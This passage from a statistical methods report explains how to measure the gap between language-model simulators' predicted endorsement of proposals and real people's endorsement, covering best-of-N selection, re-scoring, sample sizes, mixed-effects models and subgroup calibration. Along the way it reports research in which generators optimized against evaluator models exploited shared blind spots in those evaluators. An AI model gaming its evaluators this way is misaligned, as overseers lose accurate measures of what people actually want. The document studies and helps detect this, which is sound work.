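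Weighting each candidate's real endorsement by $p_r$ and summing gives the expected real endorsement of a best-of-N winner. With 100 candidates and N = 16, the top candidate wins 16% of the time, one of the top ten wins 84%, and one of the top twenty wins 98%. Human ratings of the top twenty therefore cover nearly all the likely winners when N is 16 or more, and ratings of a random sample from the rest of the pool cover smaller N.

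Aouad and colleagues average over subsets in this way with 8,192 responses per prompt, which they can do because a model supplies the gold scores. When people supply the scores, the method is weak at the largest values of N. If N equals the size of the pool, the result for each question depends on a single draft, and only adding questions can make the overall estimate more reliable.

The weights are a special case of a method that Lin and colleagues use to estimate responses to one distribution of texts from responses to another. Each response is weighted by the text's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The method requires overlap, meaning that any text the optimized system can produce could also have appeared in the original set. Lin and colleagues expect this condition to cause little trouble in practice. Best-of-N formally satisfies it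 because every selected draft came from the original generator, but a draft that appears once in a thousand will usually be missing from a random arm of fifty drafts. A generator trained against the simulator may write texts that the original generator almost never would, in which case people have to judge the trained generator's own output.

### Re-scoring the winners

Before asking people about the winning proposals, the researchers score those proposals again using fresh draws from the same simulator. The new scores played no part in choosing the winners, so they exclude any luck in the original scores that put those proposals first. The figures below add re-scoring to the invented example from earlier.

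| | Random candidates | Selected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated score at selection | 54 | 68 |
| Simulated score from fresh draws | 54 | 65 |
| Real endorsement | 51 | 59 |

The winners' simulated endorsement falls from 68% to 65% when the simulator scores them again, and real people endorse them at a rate of 59%. Of the 9-point shortfall, 3 points come from the simulator's sampling noise and 6 from its disagreement with people. The random arm shows that 3 points of that disagreement existed without any selection. Subtracting those 3 points leaves an overoptimization gap of 6 points, half from noise and half from persistent error that selection picked out. The average for random candidates should not change on re-scoring, because they were not selected for their scores. If it moves by more than chance allows, the simulator has probably changed since the first scoring.

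Drawing more simulated answers per candidate is an easy way to reduce noise, but it doesn't reduce persistent error, which needs a different remedy. If a score is the share of "yes" among 100 independently sampled votes, noise alone gives it a standard deviation of up to 5 points. With 400 votes, the maximum is 2.5. In the earlier normal model with N = 16, the gap was 6.2 points. If that model's 5-point error combined sampling noise of 3 points with a persistent error of 4, re-scoring would remove 2.2 points of the gap and leave 4.0.

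A fresh draw has to vary everything that varied by chance the first time. That includes the simulator's sampled answers, the order of the candidates, and the simulated people themselves if they were a random sample from a larger population. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so running it again on the same input adds no information. The researchers also can't use the new scores to select a candidate. If they re-score the ten best candidates and release the one with the highest new score, its new score is inflated too, and they need a third round of scoring to get an unbiased figure.

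*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also repeated its scoring, but to check a language model's grades of chatbot responses for traits such as flattery. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when independent runs agree perfectly, exceeded 0.88 for all four traits. If a simulator of endorsement were this consistent when scoring candidates on a single question, a winner's lead of 14 points would shrink to a little over 12 on re-scoring, though the simulator could still agree poorly with people.

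### Why a second simulator cannot replace people

Asking a different model instead of people avoids the expense of human labels, which Gao and colleagues call a major challenge in studying overoptimization, but the two models may overrate the same proposals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one of several studies that measured this kind of overlap, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate.

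This suggests taking the second simulator from another company, but that may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judged which of two responses people would prefer, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Predicting endorsement is more like this task than like a multiple-choice test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. Shared training data and disagreement among the human raters could each explain this, but the data could not separate the two.

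Optimization can exploit what evaluator models have in common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator against the average verdict of four evaluator models from different families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the generator still appeared to find strategies that worked on all four.

If a second simulator shows no improvement in the winning proposals, the developer has good reason to distrust the first. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found cases in which optimizing against one reward model did not raise the score from another trained on the same data. Agreement between the two simulators is a much weaker reason to trust the first, since some failures in Eisenstein et al.'s experiments went undetected by every reward model in the group. Disagreement is also an imperfect signal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*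 (2026) cites work by Gleave and Irving in which the uncertainty estimated from a group of reward models was only weakly related to their actual error.

### Which people

Contributors are the people whose opinions the system used. For a joint statement by twelve committee members, they are also the population that matters, and the researchers should ask all twelve. For a city policy drafted from 200 interviews, the researchers need to find out whether other residents would endorse it. Those residents may respond differently from the 200 because the policy reflects other people's concerns, because the optimizer fitted it to simulated versions of the 200, or because being interviewed makes people more favorable to the result.

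A random split can separate these explanations. The researchers interview everyone in the sample but give the system interviews from only half of them, the contributors. Both halves have then been consulted. The simulator can still use the held-out half's interviews to predict their answers, as long as those predictions don't affect which proposal is chosen. Suppose simulated and real endorsement average 70% and 64% among the contributors, and 65% and 60% among the held-out half. The winning proposal suits the contributors better, but the gaps are similar, at 6 and 5 points, so the simulator overestimates endorsement only slightly more for the contributors. Comparing the held-out half with strangers who gave no interview shows whether being consulted had an effect of its own.

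The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* came from 52 countries, and all belonged to a group of 1,500 people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues used the earlier ratings to train two models, one on everyone's pooled preferences and one that also learned each individual's preferences. In blind conversations, the participants preferred both to the original model. This is strong evidence about people whose ratings helped to train the models, but people who had not contributed ratings might have shown a weaker preference. About two thirds of the original group did not take part in the second study, and those who did may have felt differently about chatbots.

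A simulator tuned on residents' answers about parking charges has learned how residents in general react to such charges, so it may predict a new resident's answer well but do much worse on a topic that nobody has discussed. The comparison therefore needs to test new people on familiar topics, familiar people on new topics, and new people on new topics. *PRISM-X* tests familiar people on a new topic, because one of its four conversation topics, emotional wellbeing, was absent from the training data. The trained models' advantage on that topic was not detectably different from their advantage on the others. That result is reassuring, although a conversation about one's feelings is very different from a question about a contested policy.

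A panel can also differ from the simulated population. If 40% of people over fifty and 70% of younger people endorse a proposal, a perfect simulator of a population split evenly between the two groups predicts 55% endorsement. But if only a quarter of an online panel is over fifty, 62.5% of the panel will endorse the proposal, and the simulator will seem to understate endorsement by 7.5 points. The random arm cancels this difference only if the age groups disagree by the same amount about random candidates as about winners. The best solution is to simulate each panel member, as Kirk and colleagues did by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile. An alternative is to weight the panel to match the simulated population, but this corrects only for the traits included in the weights.

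### Which question

People should answer the same question the simulator predicted. If the simulator predicts support on a scale from 0 to 100 and the survey asks for a yes or no, part of the gap comes from converting between the two. In Gröner and Chiou's study, the simulated participants first decided whether a summary was appropriate and edited it only if it was not, whereas people rated its appropriateness from 0 to 100 and could then edit it. Gröner and Chiou set the appropriateness ratings aside because the simulation had no comparable measure. The simulation also covered more articles and more target audiences.

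The simulator should have the same information as the participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes consumer research that distinguished simulated respondents "blinded" to the experimental design from a model asked directly to estimate the effects. A prompt that calls a draft "the compromise chosen for its broad appeal" gives the simulator information that participants don't have. The simulator and the participants must also judge identical text. When simulated participants in *PRISM-X* read the real participants' conversations, they picked the person's favorite of four models 40.1% of the time. When they held their own conversations instead, the figure fell to 32.3%, against 25% for guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because they were judging different conversations.

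The word "endorse" may mean "prefer" to one person and "could live with" to another. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes checking for this before the survey by having language models answer as members of different demographic groups, then examining their reasoning for signs that some groups interpret the question differently. This is a sensible use of simulation because people still answer the survey itself. A short pilot with real people is also needed, because a simulator can miss the same ambiguity both when checking the question and when predicting the answers.

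#### Ratings, choices and endorsements

A pairwise choice between a winner and a random candidate measures the real gain from optimization. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), people chose between product descriptions from a model trained on simulated audiences and those from its untrained baseline. They picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. To calculate the overoptimization gap, researchers also need the simulator's predicted win rate for the same pairs. If the simulator predicts 70%, it overstates the win rate by about 14 percentage points. Pairwise choices cannot measure the pre-selection gap, because a person may prefer one draft to another but reject both.

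Ratings measure levels of support, but their averages can mislead. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that averaging whole-number ratings can reverse a preference. Suppose people round their support up to the next whole number. Everyone's support for draft A is 3.0, so its average rating is 3. Half the people support draft B at 3.1 and half at 2.5, so they rate it 4 and 3. Its average rating is 3.5, although its average support is only 2.8. People also use scales differently, and someone whose ratings run from 0 to 100 affects the average more than someone who stays between 40 and 60. When Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the standard method on stories from four sizes of GPT-3 and from human writers, five-point ratings recovered only two of the five preferences they expected.

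A yes-or-no question about endorsement avoids both problems and gives a percentage that can be compared directly with a predicted approval rate. But it doesn't record how strongly people feel, so it may miss small differences. In *PRISM-X*, ratings from 0 to 100 detected a 1.46-point advantage for the individually trained model over the pooled one, while rankings did not. A good compromise is to ask the yes-or-no question first, as the main outcome, and then ask for a rating.

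#### Blinding, order and length

Participants should not know which arm a proposal came from. If the deployed system will disclose that an AI wrote the text, every proposal in the study, including the human-written ones, should carry the same disclosure, and the simulator's input should include it too.

Both people and simulators need to see the proposals in random order, but order affects simulators more. In *PRISM-X*, which shuffled the four models in each trial, people ranked the model in each position first between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated participants who held their own conversations ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the model in the last position best in 7.2%. If a simulator ranks candidates in a fixed order, the top candidate may have won because of its position. Seeing several proposals can also change how people judge each one, because a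 weak draft makes the next look better. If the simulator scored each draft alone, researchers can check for this effect by analysing each person's first judgment separately.

Selected texts often score higher because they are longer. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's first response multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose it. The trained models wrote longer responses, and adjusting for length reduced their advantage, especially for the pooled model. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar adjustment by fitting a logistic regression to labelers' choices, with one term for each model and one for the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then setting the lengths equal.

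The main estimate of the gap should not include the adjustment for length, because if the system will release long proposals, people's response to those long proposals is what matters. The adjustment helps explain the gap. In *PRISM-X*, simulated and real participants favored length to a similar degree, so length could raise both scores without creating much of a gap. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models favored length more than people did, and an optimizer can exploit that difference. Applying the same length limit to every arm reduces the problem from the start.

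### How consistent people are

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a simulator cannot be expected to match every individual answer. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over several weeks. At least two weeks later, they answered 88 of the questions again under the same experimental conditions. Their second answers matched the first with an average accuracy of 81.72%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. Language models with access to each person's other answers reached 71.72%.

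Toubia and colleagues express this as about 88% of the human benchmark. But random guessing scored 59.17%, so the models closed only 56% of the gap between guessing and a person's own consistency. An endorsement study can obtain the same benchmark by asking some participants about the same proposals, in the same wording, two weeks later. Major news on the topic in between would spoil the comparison.

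A person's consistency is a useful benchmark for a simulator's accuracy, but a simulator can exceed it. If someone would endorse a proposal on 80% of occasions, two of their answers agree 68% of the time, but a simulator that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time. Kirk and colleagues use a different benchmark that needs no second survey. They compared each participant's ratings with a ranking the participant gave moments later, and the favorite matched in 68.8% of trials. This measures how well two kinds of question agree, so it provides little evidence about whether opinions last.

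Individual inconsistency does not explain a large gap between simulated and real averages, because changes of mind largely cancel out across many people. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,000 people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45.1% refused it the first time and 44.8% the second time, although some individuals presumably changed their answers. Only 4.0% of the simulated people refused, an error of 41 points.

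### From pattern to cause

The arms, the re-scoring and the choice of people together narrow down what could explain a gap. The table lists the likely causes, and more than one can operate at once.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps in all arms | The simulator overstates approval in general, or the survey question differs from the one it predicted | Compare the wording, then subtract the gap from future scores |
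| Gaps for random and selected candidates, but none for human-written proposals | The simulator overrates machine-written drafts | Validate it on the generator's own output |
| A gap that grows with N and mostly disappears on re-scoring | Sampling noise | Draw more simulated answers per candidate |
| A gap that grows with N and survives re-scoring | Persistent errors about particular proposals, or exaggerated differences between them | Check whether the simulator ranks drafts on the same question correctly |
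| A gap for held-out people but not for contributors | The simulator fits the contributors' data too closely | Score candidates with profiles that the optimizer has not used |
| A gap only with a different panel | The panel and the simulated population differ | Simulate the actual panel, or weight it |
| Real endorsement that falls as N rises | The simulator rewards something people dislike, or greatly overrates a few rare drafts | Return to a smaller N and ask people what they dislike about the winners |

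## How many participants and how many proposals

In a small study, chance alone can create or hide a gap between simulated and real endorsement. For a single proposal, a short formula gives the number of people to ask. To learn how a system's proposals fare in general, researchers also need to test enough proposals, because with only a few, recruiting more people soon stops improving the result.

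### Independent answers

The sample sizes here follow two common conventions. When the true gap is zero, a test for gaps in either direction should find one only 5% of the time. When the true gap equals the study's *minimum detectable gap*, $\delta$, the test should find it 80% of the time. The researchers set $\delta$ to the smallest gap they care about.

Suppose a simulator predicts the approval rate of one proposal, and $n$ people each say whether they endorse it. If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. It varies from sample to sample around the true gap, so it clears that threshold 80% of the time only if the true gap lies another 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable gap is therefore 2.80 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

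$$n = \frac{7.85\; p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where 7.85 is the square of that 2.80 before rounding. Near 50% approval, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 785 independent answers. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so 2.5 points takes about 3,140, while 10 points takes only about 200. At 80% approval answers vary less, and 5 points takes about 500.

This calculation treats the simulated endorsement as an exact number, which is reasonable if the developer generates enough simulated answers to make their sampling noise negligible.

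When real endorsement is compared between two arms, both estimates have sampling error, which doubles the variance. With separate people in each arm, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 answers per arm, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390. The same sample sizes apply to the overoptimization gap, because only the real gain from selection has to be measured with a survey.

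Explaining a shortfall therefore takes many more answers than detecting it. In the invented example from earlier, the winners' real endorsement was 9 points below the prediction, and 6 of those points came from selection. About 240 answers would usually be enough to detect the 9-point shortfall. Detecting the 6 points due to selection would take about 1,090 answers in each arm, or about nine times as many in total.

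### Asking each person about both kinds of proposal

If the same people judge a random candidate and a winner, each person gives two answers, and some of the variation between people cancels. A person who approves of nearly everything raises both averages and leaves the difference alone. If $r$ is the correlation between a person's two answers, the number of people is

$$\frac{7.85 \times 2p(1-p)(1-r)}{\delta^2}$$

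| Design | People to detect 5 points | People to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate people in each arm | 3,140 | 785 |
| Same people, r = 0 | 1,570 | 390 |
| Same people, r = 0.3 | 1,100 | 275 |
| Same people, r = 0.5 | 785 | 195 |

When approval is near 50%, a correlation of 0.5 means that a quarter of people endorse exactly one of the two proposals. Only those people affect the estimated difference, so a pilot that counts them is enough to choose a row of the table.

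*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two language models. Both should answer the same questions, and the analyst should work with the difference between their scores on each one. In his worked example, Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of half.

The drawback is that judging one proposal can affect how a person judges the next, which is another reason to randomize the order.

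### Proposals are a sample too

The 785 answers in the first calculation could all concern one proposal. They would establish the gap for that proposal, which is all a town council needs if it is about to adopt that proposal. A developer who wants to predict the gap for the system's next hundred proposals has to treat the tested proposals as a sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, draw the same distinction for AI benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the American standards agency that published their work, notes that evaluators may not make clear which one they are estimating.

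Psychologists have studied this problem in experiments where people respond to words, faces or other "targets". Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. They suspect that researchers mistakenly think only the number of participants matters.

To see why it isn't enough, let $D_{ij}$ be the simulated minus the real answer of person $i$ to proposal $j$, in percentage points:

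$$D_{ij} = G + t_j + a_i + e_{ij}$$

$G$ is the average gap that the study aims to estimate. The term $t_j$ is the simulator's extra error on proposal $j$, and $a_i$ reflects how much more or less approving person $i$ is than the simulator expects. The residual $e_{ij}$ contains everything else, including the person's particular reaction to that proposal. Suppose $m$ people give $n$ answers about $q$ proposals, with the same number of answers per person and per proposal. The variance of the average is then

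$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_T$, $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the proposal, person and residual terms. More people and more answers shrink the second and third terms but leave the first one unchanged. As a result, the minimum detectable gap cannot fall below $2.80\,\sigma_T/\sqrt{q}$, however many people answer.

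Suppose the simulator's error varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 10 points. A yes-or-no answer near 50% approval has a variance of 2,500 (a standard deviation of 50 points), of which the proposals then account for 100. If each person judges one proposal, the minimum detectable gap in points is as follows:

| Proposals | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
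| 20 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

With 20 proposals, recruiting ten times as many people lowers the detectable gap by only about one point. However many people take part, the smallest detectable gap is actually about 6.6 points, slightly higher than shown because the researchers have to estimate the variation between proposals from only 20 of them.

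The problem is this large even though proposals account for only 4% of the variance in individual answers, and the share can be much larger. Judd and colleagues report a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces, and differences between the faces accounted for 26% of the variance. They also calculate power, the probability of detecting a true effect, for an experiment with an effect of half a standard deviation. If the experiment has only 8 targets, such as faces, and they account for 30% of the variance, power by their formula is about 20% even with unlimited participants. With 32 targets, the limit rises to about 70%.

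#### What counts as another proposal

A question yields only one winner for each value of N, so 100 winners normally require 100 questions. A developer could rerun the system on the same question with new candidates, but the simulator may make the same mistake about that question every time. For the same reason, ten random drafts on parking charges provide less information than ten drafts on ten subjects, so it is safer to measure sample size by questions than by drafts.

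New questions can be expensive because the system needs people's opinions on each one. Restricting the study to one subject, such as local planning, may reduce the variation between proposals, but then the result applies only to that subject. For replications, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new sample of stimuli (here, proposals), often a larger one, so that peculiarities of the first sample don't carry over.

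Participants need not all judge the same proposals. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each respond to 15 targets. The study covers 15 targets if everyone gets the same ones, and 450 if each participant gets a different set. A compromise is to divide the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 targets, for 45 in total. In an endorsement study, every group should see proposals from all the arms, or differences between groups could look like an effect of selection.

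Some systems write for small groups, and only the members can judge the result. If each committee of twelve judges one winner and the variances are as above, the gap for one committee has a variance of about 300, with 100 from the proposal and 200 from its twelve members. Detecting an average gap of 5 points takes about 95 committees, or 1,140 people.

A study usually concerns one particular simulator, so it doesn't need a sample of simulators, but a claim about simulators in general would need several. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of variation in scores on a safety benchmark, using three language models as judges. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt contributed under 0.5%. If the same holds for simulators of endorsement,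 testing one simulator with many prompts would reveal little about the others.

#### How many answers each proposal needs

For a fixed number of answers, the variance formula favors spreading them over as many proposals as possible. Research on human ratings disagrees on this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

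The disagreement may come from what the studies measured. The 2026 paper's figure of 100 raters is for mean absolute error, which depends on how far off each item is. With 25 answers per proposal, each measured approval rate has a standard error of 10 points, so even a perfect simulator would seem to be off by 8 points on a typical proposal. These errors fall in both directions, so they largely cancel in the average gap. Therefore, 10 or 20 answers per proposal can be enough to measure the average gap, but identifying which proposals the simulator misjudges takes many more.

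A pilot can provide an estimate of $\sigma_T$. Suppose 30 proposals get 50 answers each from separate people, and the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 12 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves $144 - 50 = 94$, so the simulator's error has a standard deviation of about 9.7 points across proposals.

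### Analysing repeated answers

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that the answers are independent. But when a person judges several proposals, their answers tend to resemble each other, and so do different people's answers to the same proposal. Treating all these answers as independent makes the result look far more precise than it is.

Suppose 100 people each judge the same 20 proposals. The proposal variance is 100 as before, the variance between people is 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points), and the residual variance is 2,000. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The correct variance is $5 + 4 + 1 = 10$, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. A test using the smaller standard error would give a significant result about 49% of the time when the true average gap is zero.

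The design effect is the ratio of the correct variance to the naive one. For answers in groups of $k$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, it is $1 + (k-1)\rho$. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses this formula to plan human checks of an automatic judge, with 48 items for each medical question. In the endorsement example, people and proposals both form groups, and their contributions add up to a design effect of 8, so the 2,000 answers are about as informative as 250 independent ones.

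Miller shows that the problem is common in language-model evaluation. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Asking the same question repeatedly has limited value for the same reason. In his example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the variances he assumes, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

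A common partial remedy is to average each person's answers and analyse the averages. This accounts for differences between people but not between proposals. In the example with 100 people and 20 proposals, it produces a false gap about 17% of the time. With 1,000 people and the same proposals, the rate rises to about 55%, because adding people narrows the confidence interval around a gap that may be peculiar to those 20 proposals. Messing found a similar pattern when the analysis ignored variation from prompt wording and choice of judge. As items were added, the standard confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often.

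Another option is to run one analysis on each person's average and a second on each proposal's average. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* calls this better than ignoring the stimuli, but using both analyses still doesn't keep the false-positive rate at its intended level.

#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles both sources of variation at once. It estimates the average difference between arms, which statisticians call a fixed effect, together with random effects that describe how individual people and questions depart from the average. Each row of the data file holds one answer by one person to one proposal. With one random candidate and one winner per question, a suitable model in the R package lme4 is

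`gap ~ arm + (arm | person) + (arm | question)`

`gap` is the simulated answer minus the real answer, and the coefficient on `arm` is the overoptimization gap. The terms `(arm | person)` and `(arm | question)` let the overall gap and the response to selection vary by person and by question. The model uses the estimated variation to calculate the standard error.

The researchers must include the question term even if it complicates the analysis. Judd and colleagues describe published diary studies that treated each participant's days as a separate set, although everyone had reported on the same days. This ignores the variation between days and risks many false positives. When the software cannot fit every term, which happens especially in small studies, Judd and colleagues suggest first dropping the terms for complex interactions that are probably close to zero.

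A logistic version of the model is better suited to yes-or-no answers when approval is close to 0% or 100%. But its coefficients are in log-odds, so the researchers have to convert its predictions to average approval rates to report a gap in percentage points. They also can't model the gap directly, because the difference between a simulated score and a real answer isn't a yes or no. They have to model the real answers and then compare the results with the simulated scores.

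In designs like these, statistical power is easier to estimate by simulation than by formula. Researchers generate artificial data with a known gap and the variances from a pilot, fit the planned model, and repeat this many times to see how often the analysis detects the gap. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for model evaluations that offers both a standard formula and a simulation for cases where two models tend to do poorly on the same items.

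### Showing that a gap is small

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose a simulator predicts 65% approval and 124 of 200 people (62%) endorse the proposal. The 3-point gap is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 10 points. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap large enough to change the decision.

To show that a gap is small, researchers first choose the largest gap they would ignore. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, 9 millimetres is the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same, so a smaller difference may not matter to them. For a proposal, researchers could base the limit on the decision it informs. If a council requires 60% approval and the simulator usually predicts about 65% for the winners, a 3-point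 inflation would rarely matter, but an 8-point inflation would matter.

Unlike a standard test, equivalence testing then assumes that the gap is at least as large as a chosen limit unless the data show otherwise. With a limit of 3 points, the researchers test whether they can rule out a gap of +3 or more and a gap of −3 or less, each at the 5% level. If they can rule out both, they conclude that the gap lies within 3 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The procedure is called two one-sided tests and comes from drug studies that compare two formulations of the same medicine.

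If the true gap is zero and the study should succeed 80% of the time, the number of independent answers is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\; p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the limit. The first number is the threshold for a one-sided test at 5%. The second allows each test a 10% chance of failing, so that together they fail at most 20% of the time. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* uses the two-group form of this approximation for brain recordings. Near 50% approval, showing that a single gap lies within 3 points takes about 2,380 answers. If the true gap is 1 point instead of zero, the number rises to about 3,860, because the estimate is now closer to one of the limits.

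Showing that the overoptimization gap lies within 3 points takes about 4,760 answers in each of two separate arms. If the simulator's error varies by 10 points between proposals, the study also needs at least 96 proposals to reliably show that the average gap is within 3 points, however many people take part. With 20 proposals, the tightest limit a study could reliably confirm is about 6.5 points.

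A study can find a statistically significant gap and also show that it is small. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can give any combination of results. With 20,000 independent answers and an observed gap of 1 point, the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The simulator therefore overstates endorsement, but by too little to matter under a 3-point limit.

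The limit has to be in the written plan, since researchers who have seen a gap of 4 points may decide that 5 is acceptable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its limits in advance and adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Researchers can run a similar check in an endorsement study by splitting the random candidates into two halves and comparing them as if one half had been selected. If they often find a gap between random halves using the planned analysis, its standard errors are probably too small.

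### A worked budget

Suppose a developer can pay for 6,000 human judgments and wants to estimate the overoptimization gap. Each question supplies one random candidate, plus one winner for each value of N tested. Each person judges the same number of proposals from each arm, so their general tendency to approve cancels out.

The residual variance is again 2,000. The gap for the winner minus the gap for the random candidate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between people by the same amount. With $q$ questions, $m$ people and $n_a$ judgments in each arm, the minimum detectable overoptimization gap is

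$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{100}{q} + \frac{100}{m} + \frac{4{,}000}{n_a}}$$

| Values of N | People | Judgments per person | Questions | Judgments per proposal | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 12 | 20 | 150 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 12 | 100 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 12 | 300 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 2 | 100 | 30 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 500 | 12 | 20 | 75 | 7.9 |
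| 3 | 500 | 12 | 100 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 500 | 12 | 300 | 5 | 5.0 |

Going from 20 to 100 questions improves the study far more than any change in the number of people. With 100 questions, having six times as many people lowers the detectable gap by only 0.2 points. A larger panel may still be worthwhile if it represents the population better. Going from 100 to 300 questions helps less and requires opinions on 200 more topics, and the 6,000 judgments don't include the work of collecting those opinions.

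Rules of thumb from other fields can mislead here. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 stimuli. With those numbers in each arm of this study, the smallest detectable gap would be about 7.7 points.

Testing three values of N raises the detectable gap at each value because the same judgments must cover four arms instead of two. It also creates three chances of a false alarm. The library in *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which tests the clearest of three results at a third of the usual 5% level. At that level, the detectable gap with 100 questions rises from 5.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers can avoid this correction by naming one value of N in the plan as the main comparison and treating the others as exploratory.

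All these figures depend on how much the simulator's error varies between questions. With one value of N, 500 people and 20 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 7.2 points if the standard deviation between questions is 10 points. It falls to 4.7 points if the standard deviation is 5, and rises to 10 if it is 15. A pilot to estimate this variation is therefore worthwhile before the developer commits the whole budget.

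A reversal can be harder to detect than an inflated score because the drop in real endorsement may be small. In the earlier example, real endorsement fell from 59% to 55% when the system searched much harder. If the difference in real endorsement between the two winners on a question also varies by 10 points, the three-N designs would detect a drop of 4 points about 30% of the time with 20 questions, 53% with 100 and 61% with 300. If the developer put all 6,000 judgments into just those two levels of N, a study with 300 questions could detect a drop of 3.8 points, but without random candidates it could not measure the overoptimization gap.

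## Auditing calibration across subgroups

If a simulator overstates endorsement by 4 points overall, it may be 4 points too high for everyone, or it may be right about 80% of people and 20 points too high for the other 20%. A study that reports only the average cannot distinguish these cases. Even if the simulator's error starts out uniform, optimizing for average approval can produce a result where the gap is concentrated in a minority of people.

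### How an average hides the error

Suppose a town is choosing between two drafts of a parking policy. One exempts night-shift workers, who make up 20% of residents, and the other does not. The simulator is right about other residents but doesn't register how much the exemption matters to shift workers. These invented figures show percentages endorsing each draft:

| Draft | Other residents | Shift workers, simulated | Shift workers, real | Average, simulated | Average, real |
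|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With exemption | 62 | 60 | 60 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Without exemption | 66 | 60 | 40 | 64.8 | 60.8 |

The system picks the draft without the exemption because removing it pleases the majority and doesn't lower simulated approval. The overall gap between simulated and real endorsement for that draft is 4 points. Real endorsement has dropped by less than a point on average, but by 20 points among shift workers.

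Simulators can be much less accurate for one subgroup than another, even on familiar questions. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares a survey of Americans in April 2026 with a simulated version. The simulation overestimated approval of President Trump by 12 points overall (46% simulated, 34% real), by 3 points among Democrats (8% against 5%) and by 19 points among Republicans (88% against 69%).

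Random errors can also affect groups unequally after selection. In the normal model from earlier, suppose the simulator's errors about different groups are independent. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the population and the simulator's error about it has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$, the winner's expected gap in that group is

$$\frac{w\,\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_S}\, m_N$$

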